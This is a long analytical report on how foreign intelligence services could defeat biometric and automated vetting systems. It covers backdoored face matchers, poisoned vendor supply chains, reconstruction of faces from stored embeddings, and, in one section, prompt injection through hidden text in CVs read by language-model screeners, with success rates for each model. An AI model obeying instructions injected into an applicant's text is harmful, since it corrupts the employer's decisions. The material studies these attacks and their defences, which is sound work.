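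Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on a commercial border matcher. FaceNet is also the model that a printed forehead patch disrupted so easily, so its weaknesses may not be typical. But the same kind of change should in principle work on any matcher that compares the directions of embeddings and in which people are well spread out. The main obstacle for an attacker is getting access to alter the weights before somebody installs them.

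### What the backdoor would do for an officer

Take Vogel, the intelligence officer who returns as Lund. If his service has hidden him from the model, the one-to-many search will probably not connect his new photograph with Vogel's record. But if the same model runs the passport check, it will also fail to match him with his own photograph in Lund's passport. The gate stays shut, and a border officer compares him with the photograph. It shows the same man, and most failed matches are innocent, so the border officer lets him in as Lund without suspicion.

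Merging would let the intelligence officer use an accomplice's passport with the accomplice's real photograph, so there would be no morph to detect. A border guard would see two different faces, however, so this suits an unattended gate or two people who already look alike. In principle, a service could also merge a loyal official with someone on a watchlist so that the official is repeatedly stopped.

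Both kinds require the service to choose its people before the vendor delivers the model, and to repeat the process when a new version arrives. That is a lot of work to get one officer through, so it makes more sense for a service that already has somebody inside a vendor and wants to protect a few valuable officers for years.

### Would an accuracy test reveal a backdoor?

A good NIST score can rule out only crude backdoors, which make a model do badly in tests. Voth et al. found that some older methods caused so many more errors on ordinary photographs that nobody would be likely to use the resulting systems. Two of the embedding models that Le Roux and colleagues tried to poison never learned to recognise ordinary faces properly.

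An accuracy test can miss a backdoor aimed at particular people, because the score is an average over the people in the test. If the man the backdoor hides is not among them, the model's failure to recognise him does not affect the score. The standard test that Zehavi and colleagues used has 6,000 pairs of photographs, so a fall of 0.05 percentage points in accuracy means three more pairs judged wrongly. A buyer could not distinguish that from the ordinary variation between two untampered versions of a product.

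A larger test would hardly help. Suppose a test searches once for each of 12 million people, about as many as in NIST's largest galleries, and the hidden man is one of them. At the miss rate of 0.13% reported for Idemia's newest matcher, the software would miss about 15,600 people for ordinary reasons, and the hidden man would be just one more. To discover that two people have been merged, the tester would need to compare that exact pair, out of about 72 trillion possible pairs.

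A border agency that holds two or more photographs of each person on its watchlist can run a better test by checking that the matcher still links each person's photographs. Anyone the tampering was meant to hide would stand out if the agency looked at each result separately instead of the average. But this only protects against people the agency already knows about. It has no reason to suspect that Vogel and Lund are the same man, so it won't compare their photographs.

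A NIST result describes only the copy of the software that the vendor submitted, so it doesn't cover changes that an integrator or administrator makes to the model later. Inspecting the weights may not reveal such tampering either. Zehavi and colleagues found that their own alteration to a model's weights left a mark, but they also found a way to remove it.

### Russian code in the FBI's fingerprint software

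There is little public evidence about tampering in real supply chains. The most detailed allegation concerns fingerprint software. In 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that the software that the FBI and more than 18,000 other US law enforcement agencies used to analyse fingerprints contained code from Papillon, a Russian company whose customers include the FSB.

Two former employees of the French supplier said it had secretly licensed Papillon's code to improve its chances of winning the FBI contract. The supplier, a subsidiary of Safran, was then called Sagem Sécurité and later Morpho. Its American arm won the contract in 2009, and the defence company Lockheed Martin built the product into the FBI's system. If the former employees are right, the code passed through three companies before it reached the FBI, and none of them told the FBI who had written it.

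The evidence for the code's origin is fairly good. BuzzFeed News saw an unsigned copy of the licence, dated 2 July 2008. The licence let the French company sell the finished software as its own, required both sides to keep the deal secret, and obliged Papillon to supply updates until the end of 2013. Neither the FBI nor the companies directly denied that the software contained Russian code. Idemia, as Morpho is now called, said it had developed the technology almost entirely in France or the United States, but that two components contained code from other companies, which it would not name. However, neither of the former employees had worked on the integration himself, and one, Philippe Desbois, stood to collect millions if his lawsuit succeeded.

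To breach the FBI's system through its software, the Russian company Papillon would have needed to reach that system or to put something harmful in the code beforehand. Papillon could have changed its part of the software with each update, but the updates went to the French company, and the report describes no tampering and no connection between Papillon and the FBI's computers. Papillon stated in the contract that, to its knowledge, the software contained no back door, and one of its executives said that anyone who checked would find none. The FBI said that it had carried out appropriate security reviews before using the software. Outside experts told BuzzFeed News that nobody could assess the danger without examining the code.

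The courts did not settle the matter. Desbois and another relator (a private person who sues on the government's behalf), Vincent Hascoet, accused Safran of defrauding federal and state agencies by hiding where the technology came from. A federal judge in California, Lucy Koh, dismissed an earlier version of their complaint in January 2017 but let them amend it. She dismissed the case for good on 25 August 2017 in *United States Of America et al v. Morpho S.A., et al* (Koh, 2017). Her reasons were largely technical. The complaint did not specify when and how anyone had submitted false claims for payment, and it named the parent companies instead of the subsidiary that would have submitted them. The relators appealed. In February 2018 the trial court awarded Safran its legal fees because two of the relators' theories were "clearly frivolous", according to Law360's *United States Of America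 et al v. Morpho S.A., et al* (2018).

These rulings weaken the fraud claim, but they leave open whether the Russian code was present, because the judge did not rule on the merits of most of the allegations. They don't make tampering any more likely either, since the lawsuit was about deceiving a customer. The case does show how little a customer may know about its own software. The FBI announced that the new system had raised the accuracy of its matches from 92% to over 99.6%, but no one could tell from that figure who had written the code.

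### What a vendor's nationality reveals

Governments often judge this risk by a supplier's home country. The question is hard to avoid in biometrics because several leading suppliers, such as Idemia and NEC, are foreign to many of the countries that use them. In 2009, while the FBI was choosing its fingerprint supplier, John Kline, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, warned the FBI's director that giving the work to a company subject to a foreign government could pose a "grave counterintelligence threat". He was worried about France, because the French state owned part of Safran. BuzzFeed News reports that Safran sold its biometrics business in 2017 to Advent International, an American private-equity firm, but that France's state investment bank also took a stake.

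A foreign owner can lawfully pressure a vendor's managers, and a government that owns shares may learn things about the product that an outsider could not. But knowing who owns a vendor doesn't show whether anyone has altered its software, and it can draw attention to the wrong country. Kline asked about French influence, while the alleged problem was Russian code inside the French product.

Restrictions on a named company can fail in the same way. In September 2017 DHS ordered federal agencies to stop using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based maker of antivirus software. It later clarified that the order did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. A similar ban would not have covered Papillon's code, which the licence allowed the French company to sell under its own name. It also would not stop an engineer at a trusted domestic vendor who works for a foreign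 intelligence service.

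## Can automated vetting of a person's record be deceived?

A foreign intelligence service can deceive automated vetting by manipulating the record being checked, without tampering with the software. This can work even if the system has no trained model. The person being vetted creates much of the record, and other organisations hold the rest in databases that the vetting agency does not control. The service's agent can behave in ways that score as low risk, or apply under an identity prepared beforehand. The service can alter an entry in a database that the vetting software consults. If a language model reads the application, the agent can write text that influences the model.

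### Behaving like a safe applicant

People change their behaviour once they know somebody measures it and acts on the result. Machine learning researchers call this strategic classification. A score that predicted well on past cases can fail on new applicants who know what it rewards.

Suppose an agency clears everyone with a risk score of 50 or less, and anyone can lower their score by one point for $1,000, for example by repaying a loan or giving up a trip abroad. An honest applicant scores 55 because she has debts and relatives overseas. The job is worth only $4,000 more to her than her next-best offer, so she won't spend $5,000 to qualify, and the agency refuses her. A foreign agent scores 70, but his service values the post at $1 million, so it spends $20,000 to lower his score to 50 and the agency clears him.

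In general, a person with score *s* will find it worthwhile to get down to the cut-off *T* if

*c* × (*s* − *T*) < *v*

where *c* is the cost of removing one point and *v* is what passing is worth. A stricter cut-off does little to stop someone with a very large *v*. At a cut-off of 40, the agent's bill rises to $30,000, which is still trivial for his service, while many honest applicants who used to pass now fail.

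Real records are harder to change than this, because a person can't change their birthplace or erase a conviction by spending more carefully. But an intelligence service doesn't need to change a record if it picks a recruit whose record is already harmless.

Some changes that improve a person's vetting score also make her less of a risk. An employee who repays her own debts, for example, is harder to bribe. But if a foreign service repays them for her, her score improves by the same amount just as she becomes a threat, and a system that uses only the balance can't distinguish the two cases. An agency can make this harder by asking where the money came from and by giving more weight to facts that are difficult to fake, such as years of work that former colleagues can confirm.

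### The polygraph as a precedent

Governments have used the polygraph as a screening test for decades, although nobody can fully explain its results. The machine records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The polygraph is not automated vetting, because a human makes the judgement, but it raises the same problem. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same responses as a lie, so an employee who fails cannot learn the reason from the chart.

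In 2003 a committee of scientists reviewed the polygraph for the US Department of Energy, which used it to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Its report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, uses an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, to illustrate the difficulty of screening for spies. The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The committee thought the real test could not be that accurate.

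| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient enough to accuse few loyal people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the strict setting, about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. At the lenient setting, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass, keep their jobs and have a passed test on file. Both proportions are low because so few of the people tested are spies, which is the base-rate problem again. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up.

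These figures assume that the spies do nothing to influence the result. The committee found that a person can deliberately alter every response the polygraph measures, by mental or physical means, and that under some laboratory conditions this lets a liar appear truthful. It did not know whether the same methods would fool an examiner trained to look for them, and it had no access to classified research on the question. It was most concerned about "major security threats", who have the motive and the resources to practise. A foreign service could give its agent months of coaching that an ordinary applicant with something to hide could not get.

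The evidence that the polygraph works is also thin, and the National Research Council called it "scanty and scientifically weak" as a whole. All 57 studies that the council's committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four of them imitated screening. The committee expected the polygraph to do worse at screening than it did in the studies, because a question about whether someone has ever mishandled a secret may not have as clear an answer as a question about a particular theft.

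The committee nevertheless thought that polygraph screening might deter some people and prompt others to confess, because they believed in the test and not because it was accurate. The same may hold for an opaque risk score, which could deter an amateur who believes it can detect everything. A professional service is less likely to be deterred. The committee also warned that officials who trust the test too much may relax their other precautions. The Energy Department later reduced its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

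### North Korea's borrowed identities

North Korea has provided the strongest recent evidence that a state can get many people past hiring checks. Its IT workers take remote jobs at American companies under other names and send most of their pay to the government. The National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department announced charges against 14 people on 13 October 2026, including two Americans whom the FBI had arrested. The scheme allegedly ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and reached more than 70 companies. Courts have already sentenced people who helped with similar schemes. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies.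 CyberScoop reports another case involving 64 companies. The lists of victims may overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

Biometric Update has warned about applicants who invent an entire person, with a false work history, email address and online profile. The North Korean workers do some of this, but the FBI says most of the names and addresses they give employers belong to other people. A stolen identity is more useful than an invented one because it comes with a real past that databases can confirm, such as a credit history going back ten years.

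In one case, a Ukrainian broker stole Americans' identities and sold them to workers who found jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. In such schemes, helpers in the United States receive the computers that employers send out, keep them running in homes that investigators call laptop farms, and install software that lets the workers control them from abroad. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm, also filled in identity forms for workers, Fortune (2025) reports.

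The employers used both software and people to check applicants. The table's division of work between them is partly inferred from how companies usually hire remote staff.

| Check | Who or what usually performs it | How the workers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the internet connection | Software | Connections routed through the US, and a company laptop in an American house |
| Name and history compared with records | Software | A real American's identity, with a genuine history |
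| Identity documents and forms | Software, staff or both | Stolen or fabricated documents, and helpers who completed the forms |
| Interview or identity check on camera | A person, sometimes with face matching | A paid American who appeared in the worker's place |
| Delivery address for the laptop | Staff | The helper's home |

Paid stand-ins are a recent development. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the North Korean workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, sit job interviews and verify false identities, and target people who are short of money. Defences against injected video fail against a hired American because the camera and the face are both real.

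In these schemes, the automated record check correctly confirmed that a real person with a certain name had a certain history, but it could not detect that somebody else would do the work. An officer with a genuine passport in a false name gets past a face matcher in much the same way.

The FBI uncovered much of this by looking for the laptops. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In September 2026 agents searched more than 40 in Texas, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and seized about 187 devices. It is less clear what first led investigators to each address. CrowdStrike considers the farms vital to the scheme because they solve hardware, location and identity-check problems that the workers can't easily overcome from abroad. The farms are also a weakness, because it is hard to explain why a house holds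 so many computers belonging to other companies.

Earnings in the three American cases averaged roughly $15,000 to $50,000 per company, far less than a full-time developer in the United States earns in a year. Many of the jobs may have been short or part-time, or the prosecutors may have counted only some of the money. If the jobs were short, passing the hiring checks was easier than doing the work without being detected.

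This evidence is of limited use for judging the risk to secrets, because the employers were private companies hiring people they never met and North Korea mainly wanted wages. Some of the workers did steal sensitive personal data, however. An agency that meets recruits in person and takes their fingerprints would stop most of these methods, but it would be more exposed through contractors who hire remotely.

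### Altering the record at its source

A vetting agency rarely creates the records it checks. If somebody deletes a conviction from a police database, the software will find no conviction, even if it is working correctly.

Altering a person's record requires permission to change the database, or a recruit who has it. The intelligence service does not need to know how the vetting software weighs a conviction, and the change takes effect without retraining a model. Each altered record helps only one person, but shifting a learned score for everyone would take data poisoning, which is far more work.

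The evidence that states do this is weak. One man said that Russia's FSB forced him to open a backdoor into the UK visa network. The access he described might have allowed such changes, but his account is unconfirmed.

Duplicate records are the main obstacle to falsifying a person's history. A court, a police force and a newspaper may all have a record of the same conviction, and a loan appears in the lender's books as well as in the borrower's credit file. An intelligence service that changes only one of them creates a contradiction. An agency can look for these contradictions only if it consults more than one source and keeps older copies. It also needs a log of who changed each entry, stored where the person making the change can't edit it.

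### Text written for a language model

Some employers now use large language models, software trained on vast amounts of text, to read CVs and recommend whom to interview. The model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in the CV as if the employer had written it. This is called prompt injection. Applicants can hide the instruction from people, but not from the software, by making the text tiny or the same colour as the page.

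Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested this on 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements. Each model sorted candidates into strong match, potential match or no match, and an attack succeeded if the hidden text moved a candidate into a higher category. The table gives the success rates of the weakest and strongest kinds of hidden text for several models.

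| Model | Hidden keywords from the job advertisement | Hidden claim that the job's requirements had been relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, extended reasoning | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 95.9% |

GPT-5 Mini appears twice because its vulnerability depended heavily on how long it reasoned before answering. An agency that shortened the reasoning to save money could make its screening much easier to manipulate without changing the model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

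People disagree about who suits a job, so a higher category does not prove that the model chose badly. Mu and colleagues asked three people with hiring experience to rate 61 pairings. All three agreed on only 20, and in 19 of those they rejected the candidate. The models accepted about 5% of these clearly unsuitable candidates as at least a potential match without an attack, and 42% with hidden text.

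Telling the model to reject cheats and training it to spot instructions that don't belong in its input together cut the strongest attack's success rate from 81% to 41%. These defences also cut the share of honest candidates the model accepted from 46% to 27%.

Adding a sentence to a CV to sway an AI screener helps an applicant less when many others do the same. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank pools of ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When the applicants were equally qualified and one CV contained a sentence calling its owner exceptionally well qualified, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that CV up in 86% of trials, by about four places on average. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 7% of trials, but in 60% when the sentence instead told it to rank the candidate above everyone else. The advantage shrank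 as more of the ten CVs carried such sentences, and with DeepSeek it had almost vanished once eight did.

This is a measurable case of strategic classification, and it favours an intelligence service. Ordinary applicants copy one another's wording until it stops helping. A service that needs to place one person can keep its wording secret. It can also choose a candidate who is already about as good as the competition, since Baxi and colleagues found that ranking is easiest to distort when candidates are closely matched.

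Some applicants already hide text in their CVs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for hidden text in 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that employs one of the researchers. The researchers' software flagged about 1% of the CVs. More than 90% of those contained hidden skills or experience and no instructions to the model. Some dated from 2019, before language models commonly read CVs, so those applicants were presumably trying to influence keyword searches. The 1% is approximate because manual checks suggest that about one flag in seven was wrong, and the researchers looked for missed cases in only 100 of the CVs that their software had passed. The study did not measure how many of these applicants benefited from the hidden text.

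Hidden text is easier to catch than a false life story, because software can compare what a person sees on the page with what a machine extracts from the file. An agency could also prevent hidden text by accepting applications only as plain text typed into a form, but an applicant could still write instructions to the model openly and hope that no human reads them. The agency could also mark off the applicant's text and tell the model never to obey anything inside it. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, reports that this stopped every attack on a set of 104 synthetic documents. That result was guaranteed, because Barach tested it on a simulated screener written to ignore instructions inside the marked-off text, whereas a real model may obey them.

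All four studies concern private hiring. The operators of the American ATS and the European ETIAS say these systems compare records and apply rules, but their descriptions do not establish that a language model reads what applicants write. It is unclear whether any visa office or clearance agency uses a language model this way. If one does, it has good reason, based on these experiments, to test the model against hidden and visible instructions before relying on its recommendations.

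### Recruiting someone who has already passed

A foreign intelligence service can avoid entry vetting by recruiting someone who has already been through it. *Safeguarding Our Secrets* (2026), a Five Eyes bulletin issued in June about fake recruiters, accuses China's military intelligence services of doing this through online job sites. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) had given a similar warning in 2024, according to its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*.

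According to the bulletin, the supposed recruiters claim to represent companies outside China. They advertise on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork for defence or foreign policy analysts, then rank the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. Listing a security clearance helps a person find work, but it also puts him at the top in the service's own screening. After an online interview, the recruiter asks for a trial report on a harmless subject such as trade. He later asks for "more privileged information", and the conversation usually moves to an encrypted app. The recruiters pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars for each report, often from the account of somebody the writer has never met.

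Entry vetting can't catch this, because the person was loyal when the agency cleared him. Continuous vetting might, but the early signs are hard to spot. A few hundred dollars through an ordinary payment service looks like freelance income, and the first report he writes may break no rule. The bulletin advises people who receive such approaches to tell their security office, but that depends on the employee recognising the approach and choosing to report it.

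The bulletin says that Five Eyes agencies have identified people who did this work, and that some faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances. It gives no names or numbers, so it is good evidence of what the agencies believe but little evidence of how many people were involved. Beijing has repeatedly dismissed such claims as "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

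Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, argues that US agencies need to recognise how foreign services exploit CVs and professional contacts, but avoid putting off the talented people they want to recruit. Stricter checks on applicants would not address this threat and could make hiring harder.

### Getting a loyal person flagged

A foreign service could use the same weaknesses to make vetting wrongly flag a loyal official, or an informant whose accurate reports it wants the other side to distrust.

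The most direct method is to plant a false entry, such as an arrest or a watchlist alert, in a database that the vetting software checks. Adding an entry takes the same access as deleting one. An official in a country that shares its alerts with others could enter a false alert through the normal procedure, and every partner would see it.

A service can also create genuine records without altering a database. It could send the target money from an account that investigators already associate with espionage, or have a known intelligence officer contact her repeatedly. The bank records and messages would be authentic, and she would have to explain them. Somebody with her personal details could also open accounts or take a job in her name.

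The evidence for all of this is indirect. The North Korean schemes show that a state's workers can give real people false histories, since each of the 80 or more Americans in the identity theft case presumably now has a record of jobs they never held. But the workers wanted salaries, and nothing in the prosecutors' accounts suggests they meant to discredit anyone.

Polygraph research suggests that a planted suspicion could appear to confirm itself. The National Research Council cites evidence that when others believe a truthful person is guilty, that person may respond the way liars are expected to. If a false record leads investigators to suspect an employee and send her for a polygraph test, their suspicion could make her more likely to fail. If she does, they will have two findings against her that both result from the same false record.

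A false accusation can help a foreign intelligence service even if an investigation later disproves it, because an investigator whose clearance is suspended for six months cannot work on her cases during that time. The National Research Council's committee advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. If agencies applied that rule to automated alerts, they would also need to trace each damaging entry to the person or organisation that created it and look for confirmation from a source that did not copy it.

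## What can an adversary learn by testing a screening system or breaking into it?

Deceiving a screening system is easier for someone who knows what it looks for and whom it has on file. A foreign intelligence service can learn this by sending harmless travellers through and watching what happens to them, by experimenting on a copy of the software, or by stealing the data.

### The Carnival Booth argument

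The best-known analysis of testing a screening system from outside is *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper written for an MIT course. It examined the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US aviation regulator introduced at American airports in 1999. CAPS compared each passenger with a secret profile and selected some for a more thorough search. *Carnival Booth* argued that such a system can catch fewer terrorists than random searches would.

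Their argument depends on passengers knowing that staff have singled them out, which they can tell when someone unpacks their bags or questions them. A terrorist group doesn't need to learn what the profile contains. It can send its members on ordinary flights carrying nothing illegal, see which of them staff leave alone, and choose the attacker from among those.

Suppose an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and the ordinary check 25% of the time, and acknowledged that both figures were arbitrary. If staff choose all 8% at random, the chance of catching the attacker is

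0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

If the profile selects 6% of passengers and staff choose only 2% at random, a group that sends someone the profile ignores faces a chance of

0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26%

The difference is small, at three percentage points (the paper gives it as four). The greater loss is the benefit the profile was supposed to bring. By the same formula, a profile that picked out half of all attackers would lead to the capture of 51% of those who had not tested it, but only 26% of those who had.

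To find out how many test flights a group would need, Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each version of the profile and each number of flights. Once the group required four flights without a thorough search before it trusted a member, the profile did worse than random selection, and at six flights it was useless. Making the profile better at distinguishing terrorists from other passengers hardly changed these results. The real scores were secret, so the simulation used invented scores that followed a bell curve.

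The argument holds only if the group has members varied enough that the profile misses some of them, and the money and patience to keep testing. The profile must also stay much the same between the test and the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss considered these conditions realistic, and cited press reports that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had rehearsed on the flights they later seized. The rehearsals show that a terrorist group will make trial runs, but they don't show that the hijackers were studying the profile. On the day of the attack, CAPS selected six of the 19 hijackers for extra checks, and staff selected three more because of their travel documents. All nine still boarded, because the checks did not look for box cutters.

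### Can testing put an attacker off?

Martonosi and Barnett gave the fullest reply in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (2006). They doubted that a terrorist group has an unlimited supply of members or that the system judges each one independently. If intelligence agencies know that two members are connected, the system is more likely to flag one if it has flagged the other, and the group may run out of people before it finds anyone the system doesn't flag.

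They also pointed out that a test can bring bad news. In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60% chance of a flag. He would get past the thorough search 15% of the time and past the ordinary check 80% of the time, and he will not attack unless his chance of success is at least 25%. If he doesn't test the system, his overall chance is

0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 41%

so he goes ahead. If he tests it first, he has a 60% chance of discovering that he is flagged, in which case he gives up. He attacks only in the other 40% of cases, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%.

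This result depends heavily on his being alone. If the group has a second member whom the system judges independently, the chance that at least one of them is unflagged is 64%, and the chance of a successful attack after testing rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett write that similar examples exist for larger groups, but those would need members whose flags are linked or a group that is easier to discourage. They add that nobody knows the real values of these quantities.

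The original argument applies better to an intelligence service than to a lone terrorist. A service can send many travellers with no obvious connection to one another, including tourists who do not know they are part of a test. It also has a stronger reason to stay away if a test goes badly, because an arrested officer may expose his sources.

### How little an uneventful trip reveals

The Carnival Booth argument works less well when the person flagged can't see the effect, as when an analyst reads her file rather than a guard opening her suitcase. A counterintelligence service may also deliberately admit a suspect and follow him, as Cunliffe expects, so an intelligence officer who gets through without being questioned can't conclude that the service doesn't know about him.

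Random selection also makes tests less informative, provided it applies to the people whom the profile flags. If staff search everyone the profile flags, a single trip without a search proves that the traveller is unflagged, however many other people staff choose at random. If they search only some of the flagged people, a trip without a search may just be luck. Let *p* be the chance that a traveller is flagged before any test, *a* the chance of a search on each trip if he is flagged, and *b* the chance if he is not. After *n* trips without a search, the chance that he is flagged is

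*p*(1 − *a*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *a*)^*n* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

The table uses invented figures for a traveller who starts with a 50% chance of being flagged. Staff search unflagged people on 5% of trips.

| Trips without a search | Chance he is flagged, if staff search flagged people every time | Chance he is flagged, if staff search flagged people 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
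| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 29% |
| 5 | 0% | 18% |
| 10 | 0% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, after three trips without a search, the chance that the service's man is flagged is still more than one in four. If everybody were equally likely to be searched, the service would learn nothing about whether he is flagged, however many trips he made. But keeping the service uncertain also weakens the screening, since staff in this example let flagged people through without a search 70% of the time. And a search on the first trip would raise the chance that he is flagged from 50% to 86%, so the service would quickly learn whom not to send.

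Testing a border in person carries a risk that testing an airport's luggage search did not carry in 2002, because each trip leaves a photograph, a travel history and often fingerprints. If investigators later identify one of the testers, they can look for others who booked, paid or travelled in a similar way.

### Experimenting on a copy

A service can avoid this exposure by getting hold of the equipment. According to UC San Diego, researchers used eBay to buy a government-surplus Secure 1000, a full-body scanner that American airports stopped using in 2013, and found blind spots by testing it in a laboratory. The government had evaluated the scanner in secret, but it was still vulnerable to people who could study it. Face matchers work differently from body scanners, but several leading ones are commercial products that a state could buy through a front company. The state would still have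 to guess the threshold and settings its target uses.

Without a copy, the attacker can try to learn from the model's answers. Machine learning researchers study three attacks of this kind.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What he usually needs | Does a traveller at a gate have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model copying | How the model will respond to new pictures | Very many pictures of his choice, and the score or embedding for each | No |
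| Membership inference | Whether a person's pictures were in the training data | Scores or embeddings, and comparable people who were not in the data | No |
| Face reconstruction | What the person behind a stored embedding looks like | The embedding, or enough scores to work it out, and a similar model | No |

An attacker can copy a model by submitting pictures, recording the outputs and training his own model to reproduce them. He can then use the copy to design a mask or patch in private. Embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent faces, are the most useful outputs for training the copy, followed by similarity scores and then plain yes-or-no answers. A gate gives only a yes or no, and it opens for more than 99.8% of honest travellers when the photograph is good, so an attacker learns almost nothing from seeing it open again.

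To design their forehead patch without copying the model, Kaznacheev and colleagues needed roughly 10,000 queries that each returned a score. An online identity check that returns a score and lets users keep trying is more exposed to this kind of attack than a gate.

Membership inference works because models behave slightly differently on data they have trained on. Training a face-matching model raises the similarity scores between pictures of the same person, often more for faces in the training set than for new ones. If two photographs of a man get an unusually high score compared with pairs showing similar people, he may have been in that set. The difference is small in a model trained on millions of faces and clearest in models that have partly memorised their data.

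Recovering a model's training data mostly won't tell an intelligence service who is on a watchlist. The operator adds its entries after the model is finished, so the model holds no trace of them. The service can learn about them only by running a search against the list or stealing it. Sending an officer through the checkpoint runs such a search, but it puts him at risk, and a lack of reaction proves little about whether he is listed.

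Face reconstruction is the most useful of the three to a thief. An embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers, but a second network, trained on faces paired with their embeddings, can turn it back into a face, so losing an embedding is not necessarily safer than losing a photograph. The hair and background may be wrong, because the matcher was trained to ignore them. In laboratory work, researchers have produced pictures that a matcher accepts as the original person, though they normally start with the embedding and a working copy of the model.

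An attacker who sees only scores may be able to calculate the embedding. Suppose a stored embedding *x* has 512 numbers and the system returns its cosine with any picture he submits. If he has the same model, he knows the embedding *a* of each picture. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, each answer gives him one equation:

*s* = *a* · *x*

With 512 sufficiently different pictures, he has 512 equations for 512 unknown numbers and can solve for *x* with ordinary algebra. Rounding the scores makes the answer less exact, and withholding them removes the equations.

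A service that has stolen a gallery of embeddings and has the matcher that made them can convert photographs of its own officers into embeddings and compare them with the stolen ones. This would show which officers the other side has on file, though not why, and the service may not need to reconstruct any faces. There appears to be no public demonstration of any of these attacks against a working border system.

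### What thieves have already taken

The largest known theft of vetting data did not involve an attack on a model. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which kept background investigation files, disclosed that intruders had taken records on 21.5 million people. Biometric Update's *Biometrics, big data and the new counterintelligence battlefield* says the files covered contractors and people with clearances as well as federal employees. *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement*, a post by Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is therefore too narrow in calling them all federal employees. Biometric Update also says that the theft was widely attributed to hackers linked to a foreign state, and that they took the data for its intelligence value and did not sell it in the usual way.

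Such files can help a foreign service find people to recruit, because they describe officials' contacts and weaknesses. They might also help it deceive the vetting itself. A service that holds millions of background investigations, and knows which of the people investigated got a clearance, can study what a successful applicant looks like without sending anyone to apply. It could also train its own model on the files. This is an inference, and no public evidence shows that the thieves used the files this way.

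In 2019, traveller photographs from a CBP face recognition pilot programme leaked through a contractor. The Star's *Privacy of biometric data in US govt agency's hands in doubt* (2020) reports that the DHS inspector general found CBP had failed to protect 184,000 facial images. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Blames CBP For Failing To Protect Biometric Data* reports that CBP had not used an encrypted device to protect the images and that some ended up on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. No public evidence ties the theft to a state, but any intelligence service could collect the pictures once they were there.

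An inspector general's audit from September 2026 found a similar weakness at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). TSA's newer checkpoint machines compare a passenger's face with the photograph on a driving licence or passport, and the agency had installed more than 2,100 of them by April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*, the machines generally deleted passengers' data promptly, as TSA had promised. But a vendor could extract images of identity documents while repairing or upgrading the machines. TSA did not track when this happened and could not verify that the vendor had deleted the copies.

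The public summary does not establish that anyone misused the images or give the number of passengers affected. The detailed findings are classified, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The public information does describe the kind of opportunity a foreign service would look for, since one recruited technician could have copied the images with little risk that TSA would notice.

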